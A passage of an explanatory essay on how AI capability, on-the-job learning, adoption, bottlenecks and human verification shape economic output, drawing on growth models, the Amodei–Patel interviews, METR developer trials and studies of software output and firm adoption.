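| Each copy gets better at its job with experience and keeps the gain | Not yet at a human level; notes and retraining achieve part of it |
| The system already has the other abilities its jobs need | Largely in programming, much less in physical work |
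| Copies can combine their lessons without spoiling one another's skills | Yes for many written notes; unproven for large changes to the weights |
| Customers allow the sharing | Probably for general methods, rarely for private data |
| Extra copies keep finding new and useful lessons | Plausible across occupations, disputed within one |
| The learning takes an affordable amount of computation | Unknown until someone builds such a learner |
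| The ability arrives almost complete | Unlikely |

The last condition matters because a trigger has to arrive fairly suddenly to cause a sudden change. In June 2025 Patel expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once developers solved continual learning, but he also expected them to release a broken early version first. By December he was comparing continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. He also expected competitors to work out how any early version functioned and copy it, so he didn't think the first company to make progress would get far ahead.

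A crude early version could still have a large effect if pooling what many copies learn made up for how little each one learns. Suppose each copy learns only a tenth as much as a person would in the same job. Under the $1/n$ rule, a thousand copies together learn about 0.75 units, less than one good human learner, and a million learn only 1.4. Under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, a thousand copies learn about 6 units and a million about 200. Pooling would therefore compensate for poor learning mainly in work where experience stays varied. If the commenter is right that AI research is such work, poor learners could already help develop better ones, provided they can do the rest of the research.

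## How capability becomes economic output

A system that posts invoices ten times as fast as an accountant won't finish a firm's accounts ten times as fast. The accountant still has to phone clients, settle disputes about old entries and sign the finished accounts, which takes as long as before. The same problem can affect a whole economy when one kind of work becomes cheap but the other work it requires does not.

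### Handing over part of a job

Let $a$ be the share of a job's working time spent on tasks that a firm hands over to an AI system, and let $s$ be how many times faster the system does them. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes $1-a$ for the remaining tasks and $a/s$ for the others, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

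If $a = 0.6$ and $s = 10$, the job takes $0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46$ of its old time, a speed-up of about 2.2. An infinitely fast system would raise this only to 2.5. But if the firm hands over 95% of the work, with $s$ still at 10, the job takes $0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145$ of its old time, a speed-up of about 6.9.

Learning on the job matters mainly because it raises $a$. A system that learned which supplier sends invoices twice, or why a partner moved a fee, could take over more of the accountant's work even if it didn't post invoices any faster.

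The formula assumes nobody has to check the system's work. Suppose the accountant does, and that checking takes a fifth of the time she would have needed to do the work herself. With $a = 0.95$, this adds 0.19 to the total, and the speed-up falls from 6.9 to about 3. Making the system infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only to 4.2, so she would gain more from a system she didn't have to check.

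In May 2026 Amodei applied Amdahl's law to jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports his argument that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. The formula gives a factor of ten only if the automated part takes no time. If AI makes that part ten times faster ($s = 10$), the formula gives 5.3.

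Customers also have to want the extra output. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper legal advice might attract many new clients in the same way. But a company needs only one set of annual accounts, so faster accounting could mean fewer accountants.

### From one job to a whole economy

AI's effect on an economy depends on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is low for designing and constructing a building, because extra designs are little use without builders, and high for two brands of the same kind of software.

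Take an economy with two equally important groups of tasks, which produce $X_1$ and $X_2$. A standard formula for total output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

Both start at 1, so total output is also 1. AI then raises $X_1$ to 100 and leaves $X_2$ unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution | Calculation | Total output |
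|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1/(0.5/100 + 0.5)$ | about 2 |
| 1 | $100^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5}$ | 10 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 1$ | about 50 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite amount of $X_1$ would only double output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to actual shares of the economy. If a group of tasks accounts for a share $c$ of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at all of them, output grows by a factor of

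$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

They put software at about 2% of GDP and cognitive work at a third. By cognitive work they mean roughly what a remote worker could do on a computer. The table gives the factors that result from these shares and from a much larger one.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
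| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Tasks worth 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.3, and calculate that unlimited free office work would raise output by less than a fifth. If $\sigma$ were 0.75, output would more than triple. People who disagree about AI's economic effects may therefore agree about the technology and disagree about $\sigma$.

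The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out any work the displaced workers might do next. In the economy with two groups of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, if those workers all moved to the second group and doubled its output, total output would quadruple rather than double. How much of this extra gain an economy gets, and how soon, depends on retraining, and a bookkeeper would need more than a month to retrain as an electrician.

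### What the growth models assume

The idea that the slowest-improving work limits growth is older than AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) starts from what economists call Baumol's cost disease. A sector whose productivity grows quickly, as farming's did, tends to shrink as a share of GDP, while the share of slowly improving sectors, perhaps including many services, rises. Growth then depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

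In one model of economic growth, machines take over more tasks at an assumed pace, and the productivity of people and machines at any given task stays constant. Bottlenecks can hold growth down, but if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas, growth can become explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu emphasized the possibility of explosive growth in their 2023 work on AI automation. In their reasoning, an economy can build more machines but not more people, so each extra machine eventually adds less output. If AI can do people's work, the economy can use its output to buy more AI workers as well as more machines. Doubling both doubles output, and the extra AI researchers produce new ideas that raise output further, so a larger economy grows faster. This works only if AI can replace people at nearly everything. If an essential task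 still needs people, their number limits growth again.

History partly supports the bottleneck view. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Charles Jones's observation that average US income has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. But all of these technologies left much of the work to people, so this history is weak evidence about a technology that could do almost all of the work.

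Daron Acemoglu asked how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving in cost:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks} \times \text{cost saving}.$$

If AI made tasks worth 5% of the economy 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reports that Acemoglu's upper estimate of the productivity gain from AI was 0.66% over a decade. That estimate fell below 0.53% once he allowed for tasks that are hard to learn because success depends on context and has no objective measure.

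Those are the tasks that Patel thinks require learning on the job. If a better learner only removed this deduction, it would add little more than a tenth of a percentage point over ten years. It would matter far more if it also increased the share of tasks that AI affects. Acemoglu based that share on what the technology seemed able to do at the time. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade. The tenfold difference suggests that the choice of inputs matters at least as much as the method.

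Jones and Tonetti combined the bottleneck argument with historical data. They had ChatGPT list the tasks in several American industries and judge which ones machines were doing in each year. They estimate that machines have improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their later growth in productivity. They call the measurement "heroic", and the results are sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation. When they halve those estimates, the minimum advantage of machines across private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

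They then simulated two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in this second scenario becomes infinite before 2060, which means that the model stops being usable.

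In the slower future, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything, so decades of ordinary growth would be consistent with either outcome. Weak links also delay the explosion in the faster future. It arrives after about 23 years in a simplified equation and about 40 years in the full simulation.

These figures are preliminary and have already changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes earlier figures, in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints.

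In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts the bottlenecks but expects automation to remove them sooner than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario the article attributes to Jones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth would accelerate, but only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. He adds that weak links might make AI dangerous sooner, because someone who used it to attack a single essential system, such as finance, could do enormous damage.

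How quickly AI capability raises economic output depends partly on learning, because the tasks left to people are mostly the ones that are hard to learn. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data drives automation. If tasks can't easily replace one another, investment goes disproportionately to those with little data, which hold back the rest, and all tasks are eventually automated. If tasks can replace one another very easily, investment may keep going to those that already have plenty of data and never reach the others. Low substitutability therefore limits AI's early effect on output but also gives firms a reason to automate the difficult work, although they can't buy data that nobody recorded.

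### Checking the work

Catalini and colleagues expect the scarcest input to be people's ability to check what AI systems do. In their model, a task suits full automation only if a machine can do it cheaply and a person can also afford to verify the result. They write the cost of checking as

$$\text{cost of checking} = \frac{w \times t}{E},$$

where $w$ is the checker's wage, $t$ is the time before a mistake shows up and $E$ is the checker's experience. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out that a start-up was a bad choice. Experience helps people judge the result sooner, but if experts' wages rise faster than their skill, checking gets more expensive anyway.

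The model counts only verified machine work as productive. Measurable work $M$, which machines can do, combines with human steering and checking $H$ to give effective labour:

$$L = H^{1-\alpha}M^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one half, machines do all the measurable work, and the amount they do grows a hundredfold. If people can verify everything, effective labour grows tenfold. If they can verify only 5%, $M$ grows fivefold and effective labour grows about 2.2-fold. The formula assumes an elasticity of 1, so enough machine work could make up for any fixed amount of human attention. The limit on growth comes from the assumption that the verified share shrinks as the machines do more.

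Better learning doesn't remove this limit. Catalini and colleagues expect systems that keep learning to take over much of the judgement that people now supply, so the work to be checked will grow faster than the number of people able to check it. Automating junior jobs makes this worse, because an accountant learns to spot a bad entry by posting thousands of ordinary ones. Using AI to check the work is also risky, because two systems with similar training may miss the same errors.

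Treating all unverified work as unproductive seems too strict. A firm that checks a random sample of 200 invoices can roughly estimate the error rate for all 20,000. Sampling is much less useful when a single rare mistake could ruin the firm, and it doesn't help when nobody will know for years which decisions were mistakes. The argument against counting unverified work therefore fits strategy and medicine better than bookkeeping.

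### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

In the February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel argued that if AI systems could do the same work as people, firms would find them easier to take on than new employees. An AI system can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and it can share what its other copies know. A firm that has tested one copy can run as many identical ones as it likes, but it can't be sure how well a new employee will do. Even so, firms hire people all the time and pay them more than $50 trillion in wages. Patel therefore rejected the explanation that AI systems are already very capable and have had a limited effect on output because of firms. He called it "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something.

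Amodei replied that there are two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for how widely firms use them. Claude Code was his example. A developer at a large company could start using it as easily as one at a start-up, but start-ups adopt it many months earlier. At the large company, the legal and security departments have to approve it, executives have to be convinced it is worth perhaps $50 million, and managers have to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Someone may also have to change permissions or rewrite old software. He expects AI to spread faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast".

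Amodei thinks it could take one or two years, and conceivably five, for trillions of dollars in revenue to arrive after AI companies have built a "country of geniuses in a data center". His caution about buying computing is consistent with this. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to commit to purchases before it knows the demand. He said that buying $1 trillion of computing a year for 2027 could bankrupt the company if growth came just a year late.

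In terms of the time-share formula, $a$ can't exceed either the share of a job that the system is able to do or the share that the firm lets it do:

$$a = \min(a_{\text{able}},\ a_{\text{allowed}}).$$

Suppose a system could do 60% of the accountant's work but the firm allows it to do only 30%. With $s = 10$, the speed-up is about 1.4, and better learning won't change that until the firm relaxes its rules. If the firm instead allowed 95%, better learning could raise the speed-up from 2.2 to 6.9. Patel thinks ability is usually the tighter limit, while Amodei thinks permission and reorganization often are.

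Their views lead to different predictions. If Patel is right, even small businesses with no legal or purchasing departments should keep employing people, as his podcast does. Use of any one model should level off soon after customers learn what it can do, and overall AI use should jump when a more capable model arrives. If Amodei is right, firms should keep finding more work for an unchanged model for a year or more, and start-ups should be well ahead of large companies with the same tool and similar tasks. New models come out too often to track one for long, so comparing start-ups with large companies is probably the better test.

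Amodei and Patel are closer than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei said he didn't believe current systems were basically AGI, and Patel accepted that adoption could cause a slight delay. Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out firms' long experience of employing people. Firms have contracts, references and disciplinary procedures, and it is clear who is responsible if an employee makes a serious mistake. Firms are still working out the equivalents for AI.

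The need to reorganize can hold back even a firm that is willing to adopt AI. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, suggest treating a firm as a network of steps. Speeding up an early step may only move the queue to a later one, so they expect AI to help existing processes most near the end, where fewer bottlenecks remain. If a system posts every invoice within an hour but a partner approves payments only on Fridays, suppliers get their money no sooner. Designing a better process takes skilled people away from current production, which may reduce output for a time. New firms don't have old processes to replace, and AI agents might shorten a reorganization that would normally take years.

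### Inputs that learning does not supply

Firms don't control everything they need for production. AI systems run on chips and electricity, and robots have to be manufactured. Even a system that has learned everything about building still needs land and steel. Chatterji and colleagues point out that if using AI takes a lot of equipment, the cost of capital is likely to rise quickly, so early success could make later projects more expensive to finance.

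The economist Pascual Restrepo described an economy in which AI eventually does all the work essential to growth. As Catalini and colleagues summarize his model, growth then comes from adding computing power. Total wages are no lower than before, but their share of GDP falls towards zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks that are hard for machines. If computing power is limited, people may keep these tasks because automating them is very expensive. If computing power grows without limit, people keep essential work only if at least one of these tasks cannot be automated at any price. With such growth, the high cost of a robot that can learn to rewire an old house would delay the automation of all essential work but not prevent it.

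Legal permission and trust also take time. A model may learn in an afternoon to prepare accounts, but a bank may want to see five years of clean audits before relying on its work. A regulator may want similar evidence before letting it sign the accounts, however well it does on tests. Better learning helps indirectly, because a system that makes fewer mistakes should earn trust sooner.

Medicine needs nearly all of these inputs. Amodei told Patel that curing a disease takes a discovery, a way to manufacture the drug and a regulator's approval. He also said that getting a COVID vaccine to everyone took about a year and a half. Polio still survives in some remote places decades after the first vaccine. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test, approve and produce. A system that made the discovery instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, making the whole process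 only about 1.7 times as fast.

An AI system could still find many drugs at once, so the number of new treatments each year might rise much more than the speed at which any single one is developed. But every extra trial needs its own patients, clinics and staff, and researchers would still have to follow the patients long enough to see whether the drug works and what harm it does. Conversable Economist suggests that better health may matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth, in which case GDP would understate the benefit.

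## What followed the milestones already passed

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years, an hour's conversation with an AI system would be hard to tell apart from one with a generally well-educated human. When they met again in February 2026, Patel said the forecast had come true. He was still unsatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't.

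### Conversation and lines of code

Patel's expectation would have been reasonable for a person, but a machine can do well in an hour's conversation or a written exam without the other abilities that office work needs. Passing this milestone met one condition for automating office work, but others remained, including reliable computer use, which Amodei still listed as an obstacle in 2026.

It is also unclear how long the economy has had to respond, because Patel was giving his own impression and neither man named a test or the date when a model first passed it. Office work had two years to change before the interview if models reached this level in early 2024, but a few months if they reached it in late 2025.

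Amodei also predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. By February 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic and among many users of its models. But he called it a very weak test, and complained that people had taken it to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described several stages between AI writing 90% of the code and companies needing 90% fewer engineers, in which models write all the code, then do 90% of an engineer's current tasks (such as testing features and setting up computers), then do all of them.

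Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, also write all the lines in a sense. Amodei agreed that counting lines doesn't measure productivity. He guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20% overall. Under Amdahl's law, eliminating roughly 15% of the work would produce that speedup. Some milestones, such as GPT-6 Astra's September score on ARC-AGI-3, are too recent for anyone to know what will follow.

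### Trials with and without AI

Programming has the fullest record of what happens after models get good at something. The early part of it is discouraging. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran the trial that Patel had mentioned to Amodei, for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, and a random draw then decided whether he or she could use AI on each one. The measure was

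$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1.$$

Over 246 tasks, $S$ was 0.19, so the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Developers fixed the tasks before random assignment, so they could not look more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. But they knew their large, mature projects very well, and fewer than half had used the study's main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not imply that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail in the same setting.

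METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results METR (2026) published in February look rather different from those of the first trial.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
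| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit, because the people who valued AI most didn't want to do half of their work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken.

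METR concluded that AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026, but that its own data were very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown is best read as applying to experienced developers using the tools of spring 2025. The gap between how fast those developers thought they were and how fast they actually were is of more lasting interest, because many other estimates rely on self-reports.

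When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people start doing things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

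These figures may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR (2026) also had a model read records of seven employees' coding sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. This method put the time savings at a factor of about 1.5 to 13. It covered only tasks the employees had chosen to give to AI, so the result can't be applied to their whole jobs.

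### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

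Not all of that rise came from AI. To estimate AI's part, the researchers compared each developer with his or her own earlier record, and with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. A simplified form of their preferred model is

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}).$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests from developer $i$ in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that developer's usual level, and $\delta_t$ captures anything that affected all developers that month. $A_{it}$ is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of lines AI had written for the developer through the previous month. The estimates were about 0.11 for $\beta_1$ and 0.025 for $\beta$. Starting to use AI was associated with a rise of about 12% in pull requests, and the gain then grew with use. At the levels of use in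 April 2026, the two terms add up to 0.38, which corresponds to output $e^{0.38} \approx 1.46$ times as high as without AI.

Because $C$ enters as a logarithm, each doubling of the accumulated lines goes with only about 1.7% more pull requests. A beginner doubles the total quickly, but someone who has already accumulated 50,000 lines needs another 50,000 for the next 1.7%. If this pattern holds, gains from further practice should slow.

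The size of the effect is uncertain. The company didn't assign AI use at random, and productive developers may use more of it because they have more to do. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows over time. Their setting was unusually favourable, with no limits on spending and strong encouragement from company leaders, so they treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

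The researchers found little sign that developers had gamed the target. Splitting up work would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers also put in only about one extra active day a month. AI tends to write longer code, though, so the growth in size is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago.

In one analysis, the gain at this company took about nine months of use to reach a doubling. Developers may have been learning which tasks to hand over and how to describe them, but better models also came out during those months. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by testing for a jump after each release, but an invented release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they can't tell from their data how much of the improvement came from the models.

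Adoption also raised output more in newer code, by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so the gap would fit Patel's view of what models lack. But the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, which models may handle better.

Meanwhile, the people who check code fell behind. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to undo did not increase, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses unnoticed faults, and code that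 works now may be hard to maintain in three years.

### From code to software that people use

A company could double its pull requests without giving its customers much more. To see how far the gains extended beyond writing code, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Developers who seemed not to be using AI at the time would have made a poor comparison, because many were probably using it privately.

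The researchers studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Stage of production | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
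| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose far more than software releases did. The usual summary gives increases of 180% and 30%, but these figures aren't quite comparable because the first includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly. Without them, the rise in commits is about 140%.

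Demirer and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a bottleneck, because people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort. With two equally important stages of work, an elasticity that low would cap the total gain at about 26%, even if AI made one stage infinitely productive. But they derived the estimate from the same shrinking gains, so it does not independently confirm the bottleneck explanation. Some of the shrinkage may instead come from AI writing longer code. If AI writes twenty lines where a person would have written five, the number of lines rises without any increase in useful work, so later stages would show smaller gains even without a bottleneck.

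Software also has to find users after its release. Patel had asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was, and evidence from four software platforms suggests that the supply of new applications has grown but their use has not. Since mid-2025 the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less sharply in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience.

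Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra applications are bad or whether people just haven't found them yet. Books are a similar case. The researchers cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. But app stores leave out the software that companies write for themselves, such as a tool that saves an accounting department two days a month, and AI may well be most useful for small jobs like that.

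### Firms, revenue and jobs

Most of the economy has no records comparable to GitHub's. The best regular source on American firms is a Census Bureau survey. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that the survey found 22% of businesses using AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points from the start of the year. The survey counts older techniques such as voice recognition as AI, and in February about half of the firms that used AI did not seem to use it for any specified task.

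Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and the July figure falls in that range. In early 2025 about 9% expected to be, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption by the end of June was in line with those plans. But figures from before and after November 2025 aren't comparable, because that month the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function.

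Estimates of adoption also depend on whether firms or individuals are surveyed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption around the end of 2025 at 18% of firms, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Firms' answers may miss some of this use, such as an employee drafting emails with a chatbot.

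These figures don't clearly support either side of the argument about slow adoption. Amodei said that large companies take longer than start-ups to adopt AI, yet large firms in general use it more than small ones do. This doesn't refute him, because start-ups are unusual small firms and a big company counts as a user if a single department has adopted AI. But businesses expected use to rise by only three percentage points in the six months after July, which leaves about three-quarters with no plans to use AI. Most American businesses are too small to have a legal or purchasing department that could be delaying adoption. Their owners may have tried AI and found little use for it, or may never have tried it.

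Profits have changed less than use. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. This 37% is higher than the share of American businesses using AI, so McKinsey's respondents are not typical firms. The share could also have stayed flat even if gains grew at the companies that already had some.

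By contrast, AI companies' revenue has grown quickly. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. Annualized revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual revenue over the past year.

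If the two latest reports are right, customers are paying these companies about $135 billion a year. Such an enormous increase is hard to explain if the products are useless. Still, the total is only about 0.3% of Patel's $50 trillion figure for the world's wages. Revenue reflects what customers expect to gain, and some are probably still experimenting. It could overstate the benefit if the experiments fail, or understate it if people get much more from the products than they pay for.

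National productivity statistics are too coarse to settle the matter. If every American software producer achieved the 30% rise in releases, and each release were as valuable as before, GDP would rise by about 0.6% over several years, since software is about 2% of GDP. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. Economists had the same difficulty with computers. As He and colleagues recall, large investments in information technology between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganized work and trained people in new skills.

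AI appears to have had a small effect on jobs overall and a larger one on young workers. In the Census Bureau's February survey, only 2% of employers had cut jobs because of AI, and none of the workforce experts Tran interviewed in the upper Midwest had heard of such losses. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that there was no widespread displacement, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

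Both findings can be true, since a firm can employ fewer young people without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace those who leave. The age pattern is roughly what one would expect if models had learned from books but not on the job. A new graduate mostly offers what courses and textbooks teach, while someone with ten years at the firm also knows its clients and its past mistakes. This match is only suggestive. Employers might also be hiring fewer junior staff because they expect AI to improve, or because something else affected the same occupations.

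### Three explanations for the lag

Economic effects would trail behind the milestones whether the cause was AI systems' limited ability to learn, slow adoption or bottlenecks, so the delay alone is not evidence for one explanation over the others.

The developer studies are more helpful because they show where the gains get smaller. At He and colleagues' company, nobody needed permission or a budget, so the formal obstacles Amodei described can't explain why the target took ten months to reach. People may still have needed that time to change how they worked. The strain on reviewers and the drop from commits to releases on GitHub are good evidence of bottlenecks, but the older code provides weaker evidence of missing knowledge.

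These causes also overlap. Demirer told Eastwood that AI tools can clear a bottleneck as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A reviewer may be scarce because she is the only person who remembers why the company rejected a similar change four years ago. An AI system that had worked there at the time and remembered the reason would remove the bottleneck, so the shortage of reviewers would really be due to AI's lack of learning.

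A large software company could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time for some teams and not for others.

| What changes for the chosen teams | Explanation that a large rise in useful releases would support |
|---|---|
| Engineers write down the history of the old code and give it to the model | Missing knowledge of the workplace |
| The company adds reviewers and testers but keeps the same AI tools | Bottlenecks |
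| The model stays the same for a year while people get used to it | Slow adoption |

The company would have to pick the teams at random, because otherwise the keenest ones would volunteer and do well whatever it changed. The third experiment would be the hardest to run. METR could not get developers to give up AI for half of their tasks, and few would be happy to spend a year with an old model while their colleagues had a new one. A company could run the experiment for three months instead, or use the delay that sometimes occurs anyway when a security department approves a new model for one division before another.

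The first experiment tests whether written history is enough, but not whether a model needs to keep learning. To test that, the company could compare a copy that keeps its notes with one that loses them, as memory researchers recommend, and count how often reviewers accept each copy's changes over six months. If the copy with notes pulled ahead mainly on old code, models were probably missing something they could learn at work and write down.

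The most valuable additional evidence would come from fields other than software. An accounting firm could record how many sets of accounts AI drafts, how many a partner signs, how long she spends on each, and how many clients come back the following year. If drafts tripled but signed accounts barely rose, her timesheets would show whether she was checking figures, which a better model might make unnecessary, or supplying facts about clients that weren't in any file.
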